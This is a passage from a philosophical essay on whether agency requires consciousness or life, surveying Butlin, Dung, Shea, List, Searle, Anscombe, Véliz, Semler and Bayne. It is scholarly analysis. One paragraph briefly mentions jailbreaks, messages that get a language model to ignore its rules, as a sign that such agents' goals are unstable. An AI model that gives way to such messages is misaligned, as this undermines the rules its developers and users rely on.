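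Dung does not accept that Butlin's planners act for reasons. He thinks they have only the higher level of goal-directedness. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain calculates where various movements would take her hand. She is not aware of these calculations and cannot reflect on them, so they don't seem to be her reasons for anything. According to Dung, a system acts for reasons if it can revise its beliefs in light of evidence, combine them with different desires, and reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether a system could have reasons of its own in some less demanding way.

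Dung's example shows that a calculation inside an agent need not be the agent's reason, but it doesn't show that the missing ingredient is reflection. The calculations that guide a person's hand have little to do with the rest of what she believes and wants. She cannot use them to decide whether to buy a bigger cup, for example. So they already fail Dung's condition on beliefs. A cat that can use what it knows about the garden both to hunt and to hide would meet much of this condition, even if it never thinks about its reasons.

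In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) separate these abilities into three levels of what they call robust agency. Sebo placed one level above intentional agency in Montreal, but the paper places two, reflective and rational agency. A reflective agent can take a stand on its own attitudes, and a rational agent can also ask whether they are justified and adopt principles to live by. A smoker who wants a cigarette and goes out to buy a pack is exercising intentional agency. If she wishes she did not want the cigarette, she is being reflective. If she decides that the pleasure is not worth the risk and makes it a rule never to buy cigarettes, she is being rational.

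Long and colleagues distinguish these levels because they think robust agency might be enough to make a system matter morally, even if it is not conscious. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, and Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, discuss the separate question of whether such a system could also be responsible for what it does. One of the AI systems Long and colleagues discuss is Voyager, from 2023, in which a language model set itself goals in Minecraft, wrote code to achieve them, and built up a library of skills. They called language-model agents a significant step toward robust agency, without claiming that any had reached it. They note that someone could accept all three levels and still insist that a desire has to feel like something. Their levels are therefore compatible with the view that agents need no experience,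 but are not an argument for it.

In a 2025 paper, which they updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton list seven capacities of agents. An agent can represent its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it, and it has goals. It can combine these into expectations about how good each action would be, and choose accordingly. It can plan and monitor what it does, and learn when results differ from its expectations. It can do all this more or less without outside control. They add that more sophisticated agents also have capacities such as memory for past events, self-reflection and affect (emotion).

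On this view, the seven capacities form a connected "functional kind" because each makes the others more useful. For example, an expectation is of little use to a system that cannot choose, and a system's choices will not improve if it cannot learn. So a capacity belongs on the list if it helps a system pursue a goal over time and in changing conditions.

Davoody Beni also regards agency as a functional kind. Its one essential property, he says, is the ability to model what one's actions would bring about. He calls this property "super-explanatory", a term philosophers use for a property that explains why the other features of a kind occur together. The number of protons in a gold atom, for instance, explains why gold is yellow, heavy and slow to corrode. The proposal explains Chai and Railton's cluster rather well, since a system with such a model can form expectations, plan, and notice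 when it was wrong. Researchers have also tried to prove that any sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model, but their claim is about what an agent needs to succeed, whereas Davoody Beni wants to say what agency is.

But a model alone does not supply a goal. A flight simulator can calculate the result of every movement of the controls, but it has no goal of landing the plane safely. A simulator combined with a program that uses it to land the plane is a much better candidate for an agent. So the ability to model outcomes may explain how agents pursue goals well, but agency also seems to require something like a desire.

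The five accounts set the lower limit of agency in different places.

| Account | Least that a system needs | What it takes to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Butlin | having learned to choose actions for what they lead to | searching ahead with a model |
| Dung | behaviour that a goal helps to predict | representing outcomes, autonomy, efficacy, planning, reflection |
| Long and colleagues (robust agency only) | beliefs, desires and intentions that guide behaviour | endorsing one's attitudes, then judging them by principles |
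| Chai and Railton | some of the seven capacities, to a small degree | more of them, to a higher degree |
| Davoody Beni | modelling the outcomes of one's possible actions | no further requirement |

None of these accounts requires neurons, living tissue or feelings, and all of them base agency on what a system can do with its states. Beyond that, the accounts conflict. Butlin counts the Q-learner in the two-room game as an agent, but it seems to fail Davoody Beni's test, since it estimates how good the door is without representing what lies behind it. Chai and Railton count the sponge larva as an agent although it cannot plan. Dung takes his lowest level of agency from Dennett, so it does not require inner representations, and to that extent his account combines the permissive view with the representational one.

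Their agreement about experience also supports the view less than it seems to. Dung leaves experience out partly because it is so hard to investigate that disputes about it would spread to every judgement about agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also omit it as a choice of method, and neither choice is evidence that experience is unnecessary. The better argument is that one can fully describe how a planner chooses without mentioning feelings. This shows that the idea of an unfeeling agent is coherent, though the laws of nature might still rule one out.

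### Trading off goals

These lists leave largely open how an agent's goals fit together. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) tries to fill this gap. Suppose a guest at a buffet wants to eat a lot and also wants his friends to think well of him. He can partly satisfy both wishes if he weighs them against each other in a fairly stable way. If their relative importance keeps changing, each action will undo what the last one achieved.

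A cleaning robot might have two goals, keeping the floor clean and keeping its battery charged. It plans perfectly, but the weight it gives each goal changes every minute. At noon charging matters more, so it sets off for its dock. Halfway there cleaning matters more, so it turns back, and a minute later it turns round again. Each decision is the best one given the weights at that moment, but the battery runs out and the floor is still dirty.

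Someone who relies on Dennett's test would not have credited the robot with these goals, because neither predicts where it will go. On his account, having a goal consists partly in behaving coherently. Accounts based on inner representations do not guarantee coherence, because an engineer can open the robot and find both goals in its memory, along with a planner that uses them. Each goal has its content independently of the other, and having both does not ensure that the robot will trade them off sensibly. Shea concludes that accounts of this kind must add coherence as an extra condition.

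Shea treats unity of purpose as another dimension of agency, which is sensible because people often contradict themselves. A man who diets on Monday and overeats on Tuesday is still an agent. But it is hard to say that a robot is pursuing anything if its priorities never last long enough for it to reach its dock. Shea also observes that this danger grows as agents become more sophisticated. A thermostat cannot work against itself because it has only one target, but the risk is much greater for a system with many goals and many ways of reaching them. Engineers therefore have to design or train their systems for unity of purpose, which is different from giving them purposes of their own.

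This is a difficulty for language-model agents. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should not treat them as normal agents, because they inherit the faults of the models inside them, including unpredictability and vulnerability to "jailbreaks", messages that get a model to ignore its rules. If rewording a request can change whether a system puts helping the user above avoiding harm, its goals lack the stability that Shea requires. This instability is a matter of degree, and models have improved a good deal since early 2025. Still, one successful task is poor evidence of what such a system is pursuing. Finding out requires testing whether it makes the same trade-offs when the wording and circumstances change.

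### Courts and companies

Organised groups also have to reconcile conflicting views and aims, and they do much of this in writing, where outsiders can see how it works. List, who has written extensively on group agency with the philosopher Philip Pettit, argues that some groups are agents in their own right. A court or a company, for example, has procedures for forming a view and acting on it, and this view can differ from those of its members. Shoppers in a supermarket, by contrast, have no common goal, and two people can carry a piano downstairs with only their own intentions.

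Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. The builder is liable only if there was a valid contract and the builder broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the builder break it? | Is the builder liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority is inconsistent because it accepts both grounds for liability and rejects liability. A court cannot issue that as its judgment. It could vote only on liability and find for the builder, but then it could not coherently explain its decision to the customer. Many organisations instead vote on the grounds and draw the conclusion that follows. If the court does this, it finds the builder liable, although two of its three judges disagree.

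The court's finding plays the role of a belief, since it rests on evidence, the court orders payment because of it, and an appeal court can overturn it as mistaken. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem with majority voting also affects other procedures. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, counts the members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only their answers to that question. To be consistent, a group must therefore relax at least one of these requirements, and often its view on some question has to differ from what most members think.

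In the same way, a group can have a goal that none of its members would have chosen. Suppose three partners own a bakery and agree to open a second shop if there is enough demand, they can afford the loan, and they can find staff. Anna doubts only the demand, Ben only the loan, and Clara only the staffing. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the bakery adopts the plan, although all three partners privately think it should not. The bakery then pursues this goal by signing a lease, advertising for staff, and applying to a second bank when the first refuses the loan.

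In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives a reason to take this literally, rather than as a figure of speech for goals that only the partners really have. He argues that we need to credit some groups with agency in order to explain what they do. Economists, for example, explain how firms behave by treating them as pursuing profit. If our best explanations need some property, List argues, we have good though provisional grounds for thinking it is real, and he compares these grounds with physicists' reasons for believing in electromagnetic fields.

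This argument alone would put groups under the permissive view, since it concerns what helps an observer explain behaviour. But groups also have inner states that one can inspect. The bakery's sales forecast is a representation, just as the vacuum cleaner's map is. The bakery uses it to decide how much flour to order, and if a clerk changed it by mistake, the bakery would order a different amount, even though no partner had changed their mind about demand.

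### Whether groups feel anything

If the bakery is an agent and feels nothing, then agency without experience is possible, as the view says. Most people find it odd to say that a company feels. List cites an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz in which participants were much more willing to attribute intentions to groups than feelings, though another study suggests that such intuitions vary between cultures. List wants a better reason than intuition. He grants that groups can be conscious in the sense of being aware of information and attending to it. He even compares his university's closure over the holidays to sleep, and its response to a scandal to waking. But he doubts that there is anything it is like to be the university.

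To support this doubt, List needs a principle for deciding which systems have experience. If every agent had it, simple robots and perhaps thermostats would be conscious. Limiting it to creatures with brains like a mammal's would exclude groups without explaining why. He turns to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, which ties a system's level of experience to how strongly its parts depend on one another.

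To measure this, one divides the system into two sets of parts, A and B. One fixes the present state of A, sets B at random, and calculates how uncertain the next state of A is. The result, EI(B→A), is high if B has a large influence on A. Then

Φ = EI(B→A) + EI(A→B)

for the division across which the parts depend on each other least, after a correction for the size of the two sets. Take a system of two switches. If each switch simply reverses its own position at every step, neither affects the other, and Φ is 0. If each takes up the position that the other has just had, then setting one at random makes the next position of the other as uncertain as a coin toss. That is one bit in each direction, so Φ is 2.

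List expects Φ to be far lower in a company than in the brain of a mouse. Most companies' departments depend much more on their own staff than on each other. A board of directors would keep working in a fairly orderly way if some of its members began to vote at random, because the others would respond sensibly. And most of the thinking in a company happens inside people's heads rather than through the connections between them. Tononi's theory also holds that when one system is nested in another, only the level with the highest Φ is conscious, which in a company is presumably the individual brain.

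This is a reasonable estimate, but it rests on a disputed theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a possible system that does only mechanical arithmetic but has a very high Φ. List can accept that example because he claims only that rich experience requires a high Φ, not that a high Φ is enough for it. The evidence for even this weaker claim comes from brains. When researchers stimulate the cortex of someone who is awake, the activity spreads in a complex pattern, which breaks down in deep sleep or under anaesthetic. Applying this finding to companies requires generalising from brains to all systems, a kind of step that the sample argument gives reason to doubt. A rival account, global workspace theory, ties consciousness to a central exchange that makes information available throughout a system, which a well-run company might have. List objects that this theory explains awareness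 and merely assumes that experience comes with it.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reached the opposite conclusion in 2015, arguing that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious, and would say the same of intelligent aliens with very different bodies. So they must be relying on fairly general features, such as processing a lot of information in an integrated way, monitoring oneself, and responding flexibly to one's surroundings. The United States has these features too. List replies that Schwitzgebel is using an informal notion of integration, and that the country would score poorly on Φ. This will convince only those who accept Φ as the right measure.

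But the view does not depend on List being right about this. Schwitzgebel relies on the complexity of a country with hundreds of millions of people, whereas the bakery has three partners and a filing cabinet. Even if the United States is conscious, it would take a different argument to show that the bakery is. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess have suggested that corporations might have functional properties that people often associate with experience. Perhaps small companies have some of these too, but whether such properties bring experience with them is what List and Schwitzgebel disagree about.

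A more serious problem is that the bakery can act only through conscious people, who sign the lease, read the forecast and telephone the bank. David Chalmers has suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the United States might lack consciousness because its abilities come mainly from the abilities of its people. A critic can use this point against the example of group agents. If a group's abilities come from its members, perhaps the experience that agency requires comes from them too.

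None of the partners felt a desire for a second shop when the bakery adopted its plan, so the company's goal does not depend on anyone having a matching feeling. But the critic can make the weaker claim that agency requires some experience somewhere in the system, whatever that experience is about. Existing companies and courts are not counterexamples to this claim, since they all have human members.

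One could try to test the weaker claim by replacing the partners with programs. Suppose three programs study sales figures, interest rates and job applications and cast the partners' votes, while a fourth places orders and negotiates with banks. If the company kept opening shops and dealing with setbacks as before, the partners' feelings would seem to have been unnecessary. But the company would now be an artificial system, and anyone who thinks a machine cannot act without feeling would deny that it was acting at all.

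## The view that agents need experience

The bakery run by programs keeps sales records, revises its plans and negotiates with banks, which is all that most representational accounts require. Anyone who denies that it is acting has to say what it lacks. Some philosophers would answer that its records mean nothing to it, because only a being that feels can have beliefs about bread or banks. In their view, a company without beliefs cannot be trying to open a second shop.

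### Where aboutness comes from

Philosophers call the aboutness of thoughts "intentionality". A belief that snow is white has intentionality because it is about snow. The term has little to do with intending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes theories on which aboutness comes from experience. If a woman sees a red cube, her experience presents a red cube to her without anyone having to interpret it. The written word "cube", by contrast, is about cubes only because people use it that way.

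These theories suggest the following argument.

1. An agent acts on its beliefs and desires.
2. Beliefs and desires are about things in their own right, unlike written words.
3. Only a system with experience has states that are about things in their own right.
4. So a system without experience is not an agent.

The conclusion covers every kind of agency. If it is true, a robot that feels nothing cannot perform even a simple action like fetching a cup, let alone do wrong. People who hold the permissive view can reject the argument because they do not think an agent needs any particular inner states. Those who think agents need representations can reject it only by disputing the third step.

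One argument for that step concerns what fixes the meaning of a thought. Suppose a boy has so far added only numbers below 57. His answers fit the ordinary rule for addition, but they fit this rule equally well:

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

The philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a boy means addition by "plus", and not some other rule that gives the same answers for every sum he has done so far. It doesn't help much to say that the boy would answer 120 if someone asked him for 60 plus 60, because people also tend to make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add. Some defenders of phenomenal intentionality conclude that no fact about his brain or behaviour settles what he means. They propose instead that thinking of addition feels different from thinking of the other rule. A pocket calculator feels nothing, so on this reasoning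 nothing makes it true that the calculator means addition.

This solution works only if abstract thoughts have a feel of their own, apart from the words and images that accompany them. As evidence, Terence Horgan and John Tienson offer the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring." It can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay, and Horgan and Tienson say that the experience changes with the meaning. Critics suspect that only the accompanying images change. Robert Wilson tested this on himself. He had the thought that George Bush was president and noticed images of a speech on CNN. When he had the same thought again after doodling and walking round the room, he noticed nothing of the kind. People who examine their own minds disagree about what they find, and nobody has a better way to check.

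The argument also conflicts with materialism. If the physical facts don't determine what the boy means but his experience does, then his experience must be something over and above the physical facts. Materialists would rather conclude that the physical facts determine meaning in some way.

Two kinds of theory try to explain how an inner state might be about something without experience. Tracking theories hold that a state is about whatever it has the right causal or historical links with. On this view, a vacuum cleaner's map is about the flat because the flat shaped it through the sensors. Conceptual role theories, which are closer to List's functionalism, hold that a state gets its content from its connections with other states. Woodward thinks that all such theories fail because causal relations cannot, on their own, make one thing be about another. But a similar problem arises for experience.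 Walter Ott argues that most versions of the phenomenal theory do not adequately explain how experience could connect a mind with the world outside it, a connection that tracking theories at least start with.

Someone can accept phenomenal intentionality without accepting the third step. On the weakest version of the theory, only some thoughts get their aboutness from experience. On the version that most defenders hold, every thought either is an experience of this kind or gets its aboutness at least partly from one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this as a claim about the thoughts that actually exist, so it allows for possible creatures whose thoughts have nothing to do with experience. An artificial agent might be the first such creature. To rule that out, a philosopher has to claim that nothing could be about anything without experience, and the sample argument gives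 a reason to doubt that anyone could establish this by studying human thoughts.

### Searle's accessibility claim

John Searle made a claim of this stronger kind in 1990 with his "connection principle", which says that every mental state is either conscious or accessible to consciousness. A sleeping man still believes that Paris is in France, because he could wake up and consciously think so. If a process in his brain could never become conscious, Searle counts it as physiology, not thought. On this view, a robot without any experience has no beliefs or desires, because none of its states could become conscious.

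Searle's argument starts from the fact that people always think of a thing in some particular way. Lois Lane wants to meet Superman but not Clark Kent, although they are the same man. Searle calls this the "aspectual shape" of a thought. He argues that no facts about neurons or behaviour could determine it and that only consciousness can. He concludes that an unconscious desire must get its aspectual shape from the conscious desire it could become.

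The obvious reply is that Lois's two attitudes do make her behave differently. She runs to the window for Superman and stays at her desk for Clark. A robot could likewise keep two files on one man, with no record that both are about him, and greet him only when he wears a cape. Searle might say that the files present the man in a certain way only to a person who reads them. But then, as Robert Van Gulick objects, he has built consciousness into the notion of aspectual shape. On a more neutral understanding, the robot's files seem to have aspectual shape.

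In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore argue more bluntly that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything else that would distinguish real aboutness from the fake kind. They report that this hasn't impressed cognitive scientists, given their field's successes. For example, cognitive scientists explain how people understand a sentence by supposing that their brains represent its grammar in ways they could never bring to mind. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many of these researchers care whether such representations count as mental. One could take the same attitude to a robot. If its inner states guide it just as beliefs guide a person, it is unclear why its agency should depend on whether those states count as beliefs.

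Unconscious beliefs are another problem for Searle's account. Suppose a manager sincerely thinks, whenever the subject comes up, that women are as capable as men, yet he never promotes one. Most people would say he has a sexist belief he isn't aware of, which explains why he never promotes women. Searle's account seems to imply, wrongly, that he has no such belief, since all the conscious thoughts he is disposed to have are fair-minded.

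Defenders of phenomenal intentionality treat unconscious beliefs in different ways. Galen Strawson denies that a belief has any content while nobody is thinking it, which makes it hard to see how the belief guides behaviour during that time. Uriah Kriegel proposes that an unconscious state means whatever a perfectly rational interpreter who knew all the other facts would take it to mean. The interpreter must have experience, but the owner of the state apparently need not. Such an interpreter could presumably read a robot's map as easily as a person's unconscious beliefs, so an unfeeling robot might have derived beliefs. The theory would then give no reason to deny that the robot is an agent, unless its defenders add that derived beliefs do not count.

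### Knowing what one is doing

Another argument that agents need experience starts from how they know their own actions. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without observing it. A woman writing a letter needs her eyes to keep the lines straight, but she does not need to watch her hand to know that she is writing a letter. If someone asks why she is tapping the table and she answers "I didn't know I was", she was not tapping it intentionally.

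Anscombe called this practical knowledge, and she illustrated it with a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. If the man puts margarine in his basket and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's notes. But if "butter" is on the man's own list, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list won't correct it. An agent's knowledge of her action is like the shopper's list because it guides the action rather than merely recording it.

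Anscombe's claim concerns all intentional action, whether or not morality is involved. Donald Davidson doubted that it was true even of people. A man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is coming out. If it does, he has made ten copies intentionally without knowing that he was doing so. Anscombe's defenders can reply that he at least knew he was pressing hard to make them.

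However, practical knowledge need not involve experience. People know many things they are not thinking about, and such knowledge doesn't feel like anything. To conclude that agents need experience, one must also claim that an agent can know its action in this special way only by consciously experiencing itself as acting.

*Against Unconscious Volition* (Bayne, 2024) discusses a disorder that lends some support to this. After certain brain injuries, a patient may have an "anarchic hand", which grasps doorknobs or lifts a cup of tea that the patient knows is too hot to drink. Patients complain that the hand has a mind of its own, and hold it down with the other one. They seem to learn what it is doing by watching it, as they would with somebody else's hand. But they lack both the practical knowledge and the feeling of acting, so the disorder cannot show which of these an agent needs.

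*A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness* proposes that a person is aware of acting because her intention to act leads her to form a thought about herself as acting, not because of bodily sensations. A robot could do something similar if it kept a record of its current plan, used the record to control its arm, and consulted it when asked what the arm was doing. It could then answer without looking through its cameras, and if the arm picked up the wrong cup, the mistake would be in the performance. Anyone who denies that the robot knows what it is doing will probably say that its record is not a real thought. The dispute then returns to whether the robot's internal states are about anything, so Anscombe's claim by itself adds little to the case that agents need experience.

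### Véliz's moral zombies

Many philosophers who write about experience and machines are concerned with moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and to be responsible for what one does. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is a conscious agent, but nobody thinks it deserves blame. They also hold that basic agency does not require consciousness, since bacteria pursue nutrients without it. So an argument that moral agents must feel may not apply to other kinds of agents.

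Véliz makes this kind of argument in *Moral zombies* (2021). In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no experience. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz argues that moral zombies and algorithms could do good and harm, as a hurricane can do harm, but could not be moral agents.

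Véliz considers eight things that philosophers have meant by autonomy and finds that most have no bearing on who is a moral agent. A chess computer works out its moves without human help but is not a moral agent, and someone who merely imitates other people is still responsible for what she does. Véliz argues that moral agency depends on whether a being governs itself and responds to reasons. Suppose a robot sees a man struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. The strain on the man's arms would give a human helper a reason to help, but according to Véliz it only triggers an instruction in the robot, because the robot does not know what aching arms feel like.

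Véliz argues that people use their own experience as an internal moral lab. Someone who imagines injuring another person, for example, may flinch at the memory of being hurt. People do not need to have felt every kind of pain, since a man can sympathise with a woman in childbirth, but they must have some idea of what pain and pleasure are like. To a being that has never felt anything, values are just items on a list with numbers attached. Véliz concludes that such a being cannot value anything and therefore cannot act for moral reasons.

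Véliz uses psychopaths to show that intelligence alone does not make a moral agent. They can report what other people think is wrong but feel no remorse, and some philosophers do not hold them fully responsible. Yet psychopaths feel pain and pleasure, so the example suggests at most that moral emotions matter. She replies that these emotions require sentience, and cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. But everyone in that correlation feels something, so it is weak evidence about a being that feels nothing but can reason about harm.

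Véliz also argues that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons, and that one can only program it differently. This was true of the software she describes, which picked out poor and anxious people as customers for expensive, low-quality colleges. It is less clearly true of language models, which refuse some requests because of the harm that complying would do, and sometimes change their answer when a user raises a good objection. Véliz could reply that this is still not a response to reasons, because nothing matters to the model, but that reply depends entirely on the claim that nothing can matter to a being without feelings.

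Most of her argument concerns only moral agency, and a chess program does not have to understand pain to pursue checkmate. But she also says that robots have no desires, and doubts that a zombie's goals could be its own when nothing motivates it. These remarks would count against unfeeling agents of any kind, but they rest on the assumption that desires must be felt, which many philosophers deny.

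### Semler's four capacities

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defends the opposite conclusion. She imagines a team of engineers and philosophers trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except consciousness. She argues that they could succeed, because consciousness is not necessary for action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, or moral understanding.

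She bases her case for action on the standard theory, so she has to show that beliefs, desires and intentions need not be conscious. A woman packing her passport for a trip to Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but the belief does not feel like anything. A teacher may want a marker to write with on the whiteboard but not feel the desire. Some philosophers tie desire to pleasure, but if pleasure results from getting what one wants, it is distinct from the wanting. To have an intention is mostly to have a plan.

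However, the woman and the teacher have plenty of other experiences. Semler says she only has to show that some beliefs, desires and intentions are not conscious. But any one of a person's desires might be unfelt even if a being with no feelings could have no desires at all. Semler also grants that the teacher's desire may ultimately aim at some feeling of fulfilment. To show that a being without experience could have beliefs and desires, she needs a functionalist theory of them, like List's. She points out that the most popular theories of belief are roughly functionalist, which is a good reason to favour her view, though Searle would reject them all.

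On moral concepts, Semler argues that a being that had never felt pain could still know that people try to avoid it, that causing it is usually wrong, and how pain affects what people do. Raffaele Rodogno thinks this is not enough. He compares such a being to a blind woman with a device that detects the colour of anything she touches. She can draw many correct inferences about red, but he thinks she cannot grasp how colours are connected with moods. Semler answers that the woman can learn that blue calms people, and even why, and that it would be strange to say she lacks the concept of red altogether.

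This is convincing about the blind woman, who can draw on her other senses, but less so about a being that has never sensed anything. Semler defends the claim about such a being with the example of a zombie, which would use moral concepts exactly as people do because it functions exactly as they do. But defenders of phenomenal intentionality deny that using a word correctly is enough to have the concept, and they hold that the zombie produces the right sentences without thinking anything.

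Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as a reason, and adjusting one's decision to it. Suppose a man can get home faster by a route on which he would injure a bystander. He has to notice the danger, count it against the faster route, and take the slower one. A system could do each of these without feeling anything. People often do what they think is right even when their feelings oppose it, which counts against Véliz's claim that a moral agent must feel the pull of a reason. Fear and self-interest can also make decisions worse.

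Semler relies here on her account of action, in which her unfeeling agent helps a stranger because it believes that helping is right and desires to do what is right. If an unfeeling being cannot have desires, it cannot respond to reasons in this way either. When a person overrides her feelings to do the right thing, Véliz can say that the person still cares about doing it, and that this caring is also a feeling. Semler's examples show that no particular emotion is necessary, but she needs to show that an agent can do without feelings altogether.

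Moral understanding is the hardest case. Semler adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, which says that someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and work out what to say about similar acts. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling, and language models now show all of them quite well in ordinary cases. Semler adds that people regularly understand wrongs they have not experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and we can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without any idea what its suffering is like.

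As Semler acknowledges, everyone in these examples has felt something. Perhaps a small amount of experience makes it possible to understand all the rest. She admits that her claim is partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without any consciousness. She asks her opponents to explain why having once felt pain would help anyone understand a very different wrong, such as disloyalty. That is a fair challenge to Véliz, but until somebody meets it or shows that nobody can, the question remains open.

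Only the first of the four capacities concerns agency in general. Even if Semler is wrong about the other three, an unfeeling robot could still be an agent in the way a bear is, though not a moral agent.

### From agency to experience

Some people reason in the other direction, from agency to experience. If a creature could not act without feeling, its actions would be evidence that it feels, which would be useful for studying creatures that cannot report their experiences. Doctors already do something like this after severe brain injuries. They class patients who show purposeful behaviour as minimally conscious, unlike patients who are awake but show only reflexes. In *Agency as a Marker of Consciousness* (2013), Bayne proposed treating agency as evidence of consciousness more generally.

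Bayne's later work on volition, meaning the states that start and guide an action, gives a reason for this. An anarchic hand pursues something like a goal, but Bayne denies that its movements involve volition, because they do not depend on what the patient believes and intends. A man on a diet may give in and reach for a doughnut, but he will stop if he hears that it is poisoned. As far as Bayne knows, such news has no effect on an anarchic hand.

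1. Volitions belong to the person as a whole and not to some part of her.
2. A state belongs to the whole person only if it can contribute to the central coordination of what she does.
3. Only conscious states can contribute to this directly.
4. So there are no unconscious volitions.

Pacing while lost in thought may seem to be action without awareness. Bayne replies that people remain dimly aware of their pacing and would stop if they saw a snake. A better-known objection comes from Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s. Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to note when they first felt the urge. A characteristic electrical signal began in the brain about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it. Some philosophers concluded that the volition begins unconsciously. Bayne answers that the signal may reflect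 a mere inclination or be a by-product of how researchers average their recordings.

The third premise matters most for machines. Bayne supports it by arguing from human perception that information people have not consciously perceived may speed up or slow down their thinking, but that they cannot use it in their judgements and plans. Experiments on blindsight, in which people respond to things they say they cannot see, are directly relevant to this claim. But even if the claim is true of every human being, it may be only a fact about how human minds work. A delivery robot's planner can combine its map, its battery level and its list of addresses to choose a route. Either the robot is conscious or central coordination is possible without consciousness, and we cannot determine which from human psychology.

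A little probability theory shows how a marker can be good evidence in one setting and useless in another. After we observe some behaviour B,

odds of consciousness = earlier odds × P(B if conscious) / P(B if not conscious).

Suppose a nurse asks a patient to squeeze her hand twice. If 40 in 100 conscious patients in his condition would do it, and only 1 in 100 unconscious ones, then two squeezes multiply the odds that he is conscious by 40. Now suppose an engineer has built a robot to do the same. It will almost certainly squeeze twice whether or not it feels anything, so the squeezes barely change the odds that it does. These figures are invented. Nobody knows how often unfeeling machines behave like agents, because nobody can independently identify the unfeeling ones.

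Nobody has validated the marker on animals either. Researchers can check it only in humans, who can report what they experience, and then extend it to other species. This is reasonable for a monkey or a rat, which shares much of our brain structure and ancestry, so similar behaviour probably has similar causes. Although common descent makes animals poor evidence of what agency requires, it makes this inference about their experience safer. A machine isn't related to us, and if its developers trained it on human writing, it may have learned to behave like a conscious agent just by imitation.

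Ordinary intuitions about which systems feel cannot fill the gap. Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, found that changing whether an agent's behaviour was deterministically caused could change whether people described it as conscious. Many people think of computers as deterministic, and this may partly explain why they doubt that a computer could feel, but it does not show whether the doubt is correct.

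In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues looked for signs of consciousness in how AI systems process information, to avoid relying on outward behaviour. They drew up 14 indicators, mostly from scientific theories of consciousness. A system meets the agency indicator if it learns from feedback and chooses its outputs so as to pursue goals, especially if it responds flexibly when goals compete. A separate indicator is whether the system models how its outputs affect what it senses. They treated each indicator as making consciousness somewhat more likely, and concluded that the AI systems of the time did not seem to be conscious.

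This method is better than judging by behaviour, but the agency indicator is weak evidence on its own. The learner in the two-room game gets feedback and chooses the door to reach the chest, so it meets at least the basic part of the indicator, yet hardly anyone suspects that it feels anything. The method also assumes that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Searle, who thought that consciousness depends on biology, would deny this. If he is right, the indicators are evidence only about living things.

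Das (2023), in *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treats these indicators as a way to monitor the functional side of agency, and proposes to monitor its felt side with integrated information theory, which List applied to companies. But Desmond and Huneman (2022), in *The integrated information theory of agency*, suggest that measures of integration are more naturally measures of agency than of consciousness. If they are right, a high score would be further evidence that a machine is an agent, but would not help establish whether it feels anything.

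## The view that agents must be alive or have purposes of their own

The programs running the bakery may lack a stake in what happens, as well as feelings. If the bakery goes bankrupt, its owners lose their money, but the programs don't change, and somebody could use them to run a shoe shop instead. A mouse, by contrast, dies if it finds no food for a few days. Many biologists and philosophers think this difference explains why the mouse has goals of its own and the programs do not, whether or not either feels anything.

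The argument begins with how organisms stay in existence. Unlike a stone, which lasts until something breaks it, an organism is always breaking down and lasts only because it keeps rebuilding itself. This self-maintenance takes energy and materials, so the organism has to find food and avoid harm.

1. An organism goes on existing only if it keeps rebuilding itself.
2. Whether it can do so depends partly on how it behaves.
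3. So its behaviour can go well or badly for the organism itself.
4. This gives its behaviour a standard of success that no designer or user supplied.
5. Only a system with such a standard has goals of its own, and only a system with goals of its own is an agent.

A shrew makes a convenient example, because it burns energy so fast that it can starve within hours. Let E be the energy it has in store. Then

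E(next hour) = E(now) + energy eaten − energy burned

and the shrew dies when E reaches 0. Suppose it has 12 units left and burns 2 an hour asleep or 3 an hour hunting. If it sleeps, it has six hours to live. If it hunts, it has four, unless it catches something. On a warm night full of beetles it should hunt. On a freezing night, when no beetle will stir until dawn in five hours' time, it should sleep. Hunting would then be a mistake, and nobody had to decide that 0 is the number that matters.

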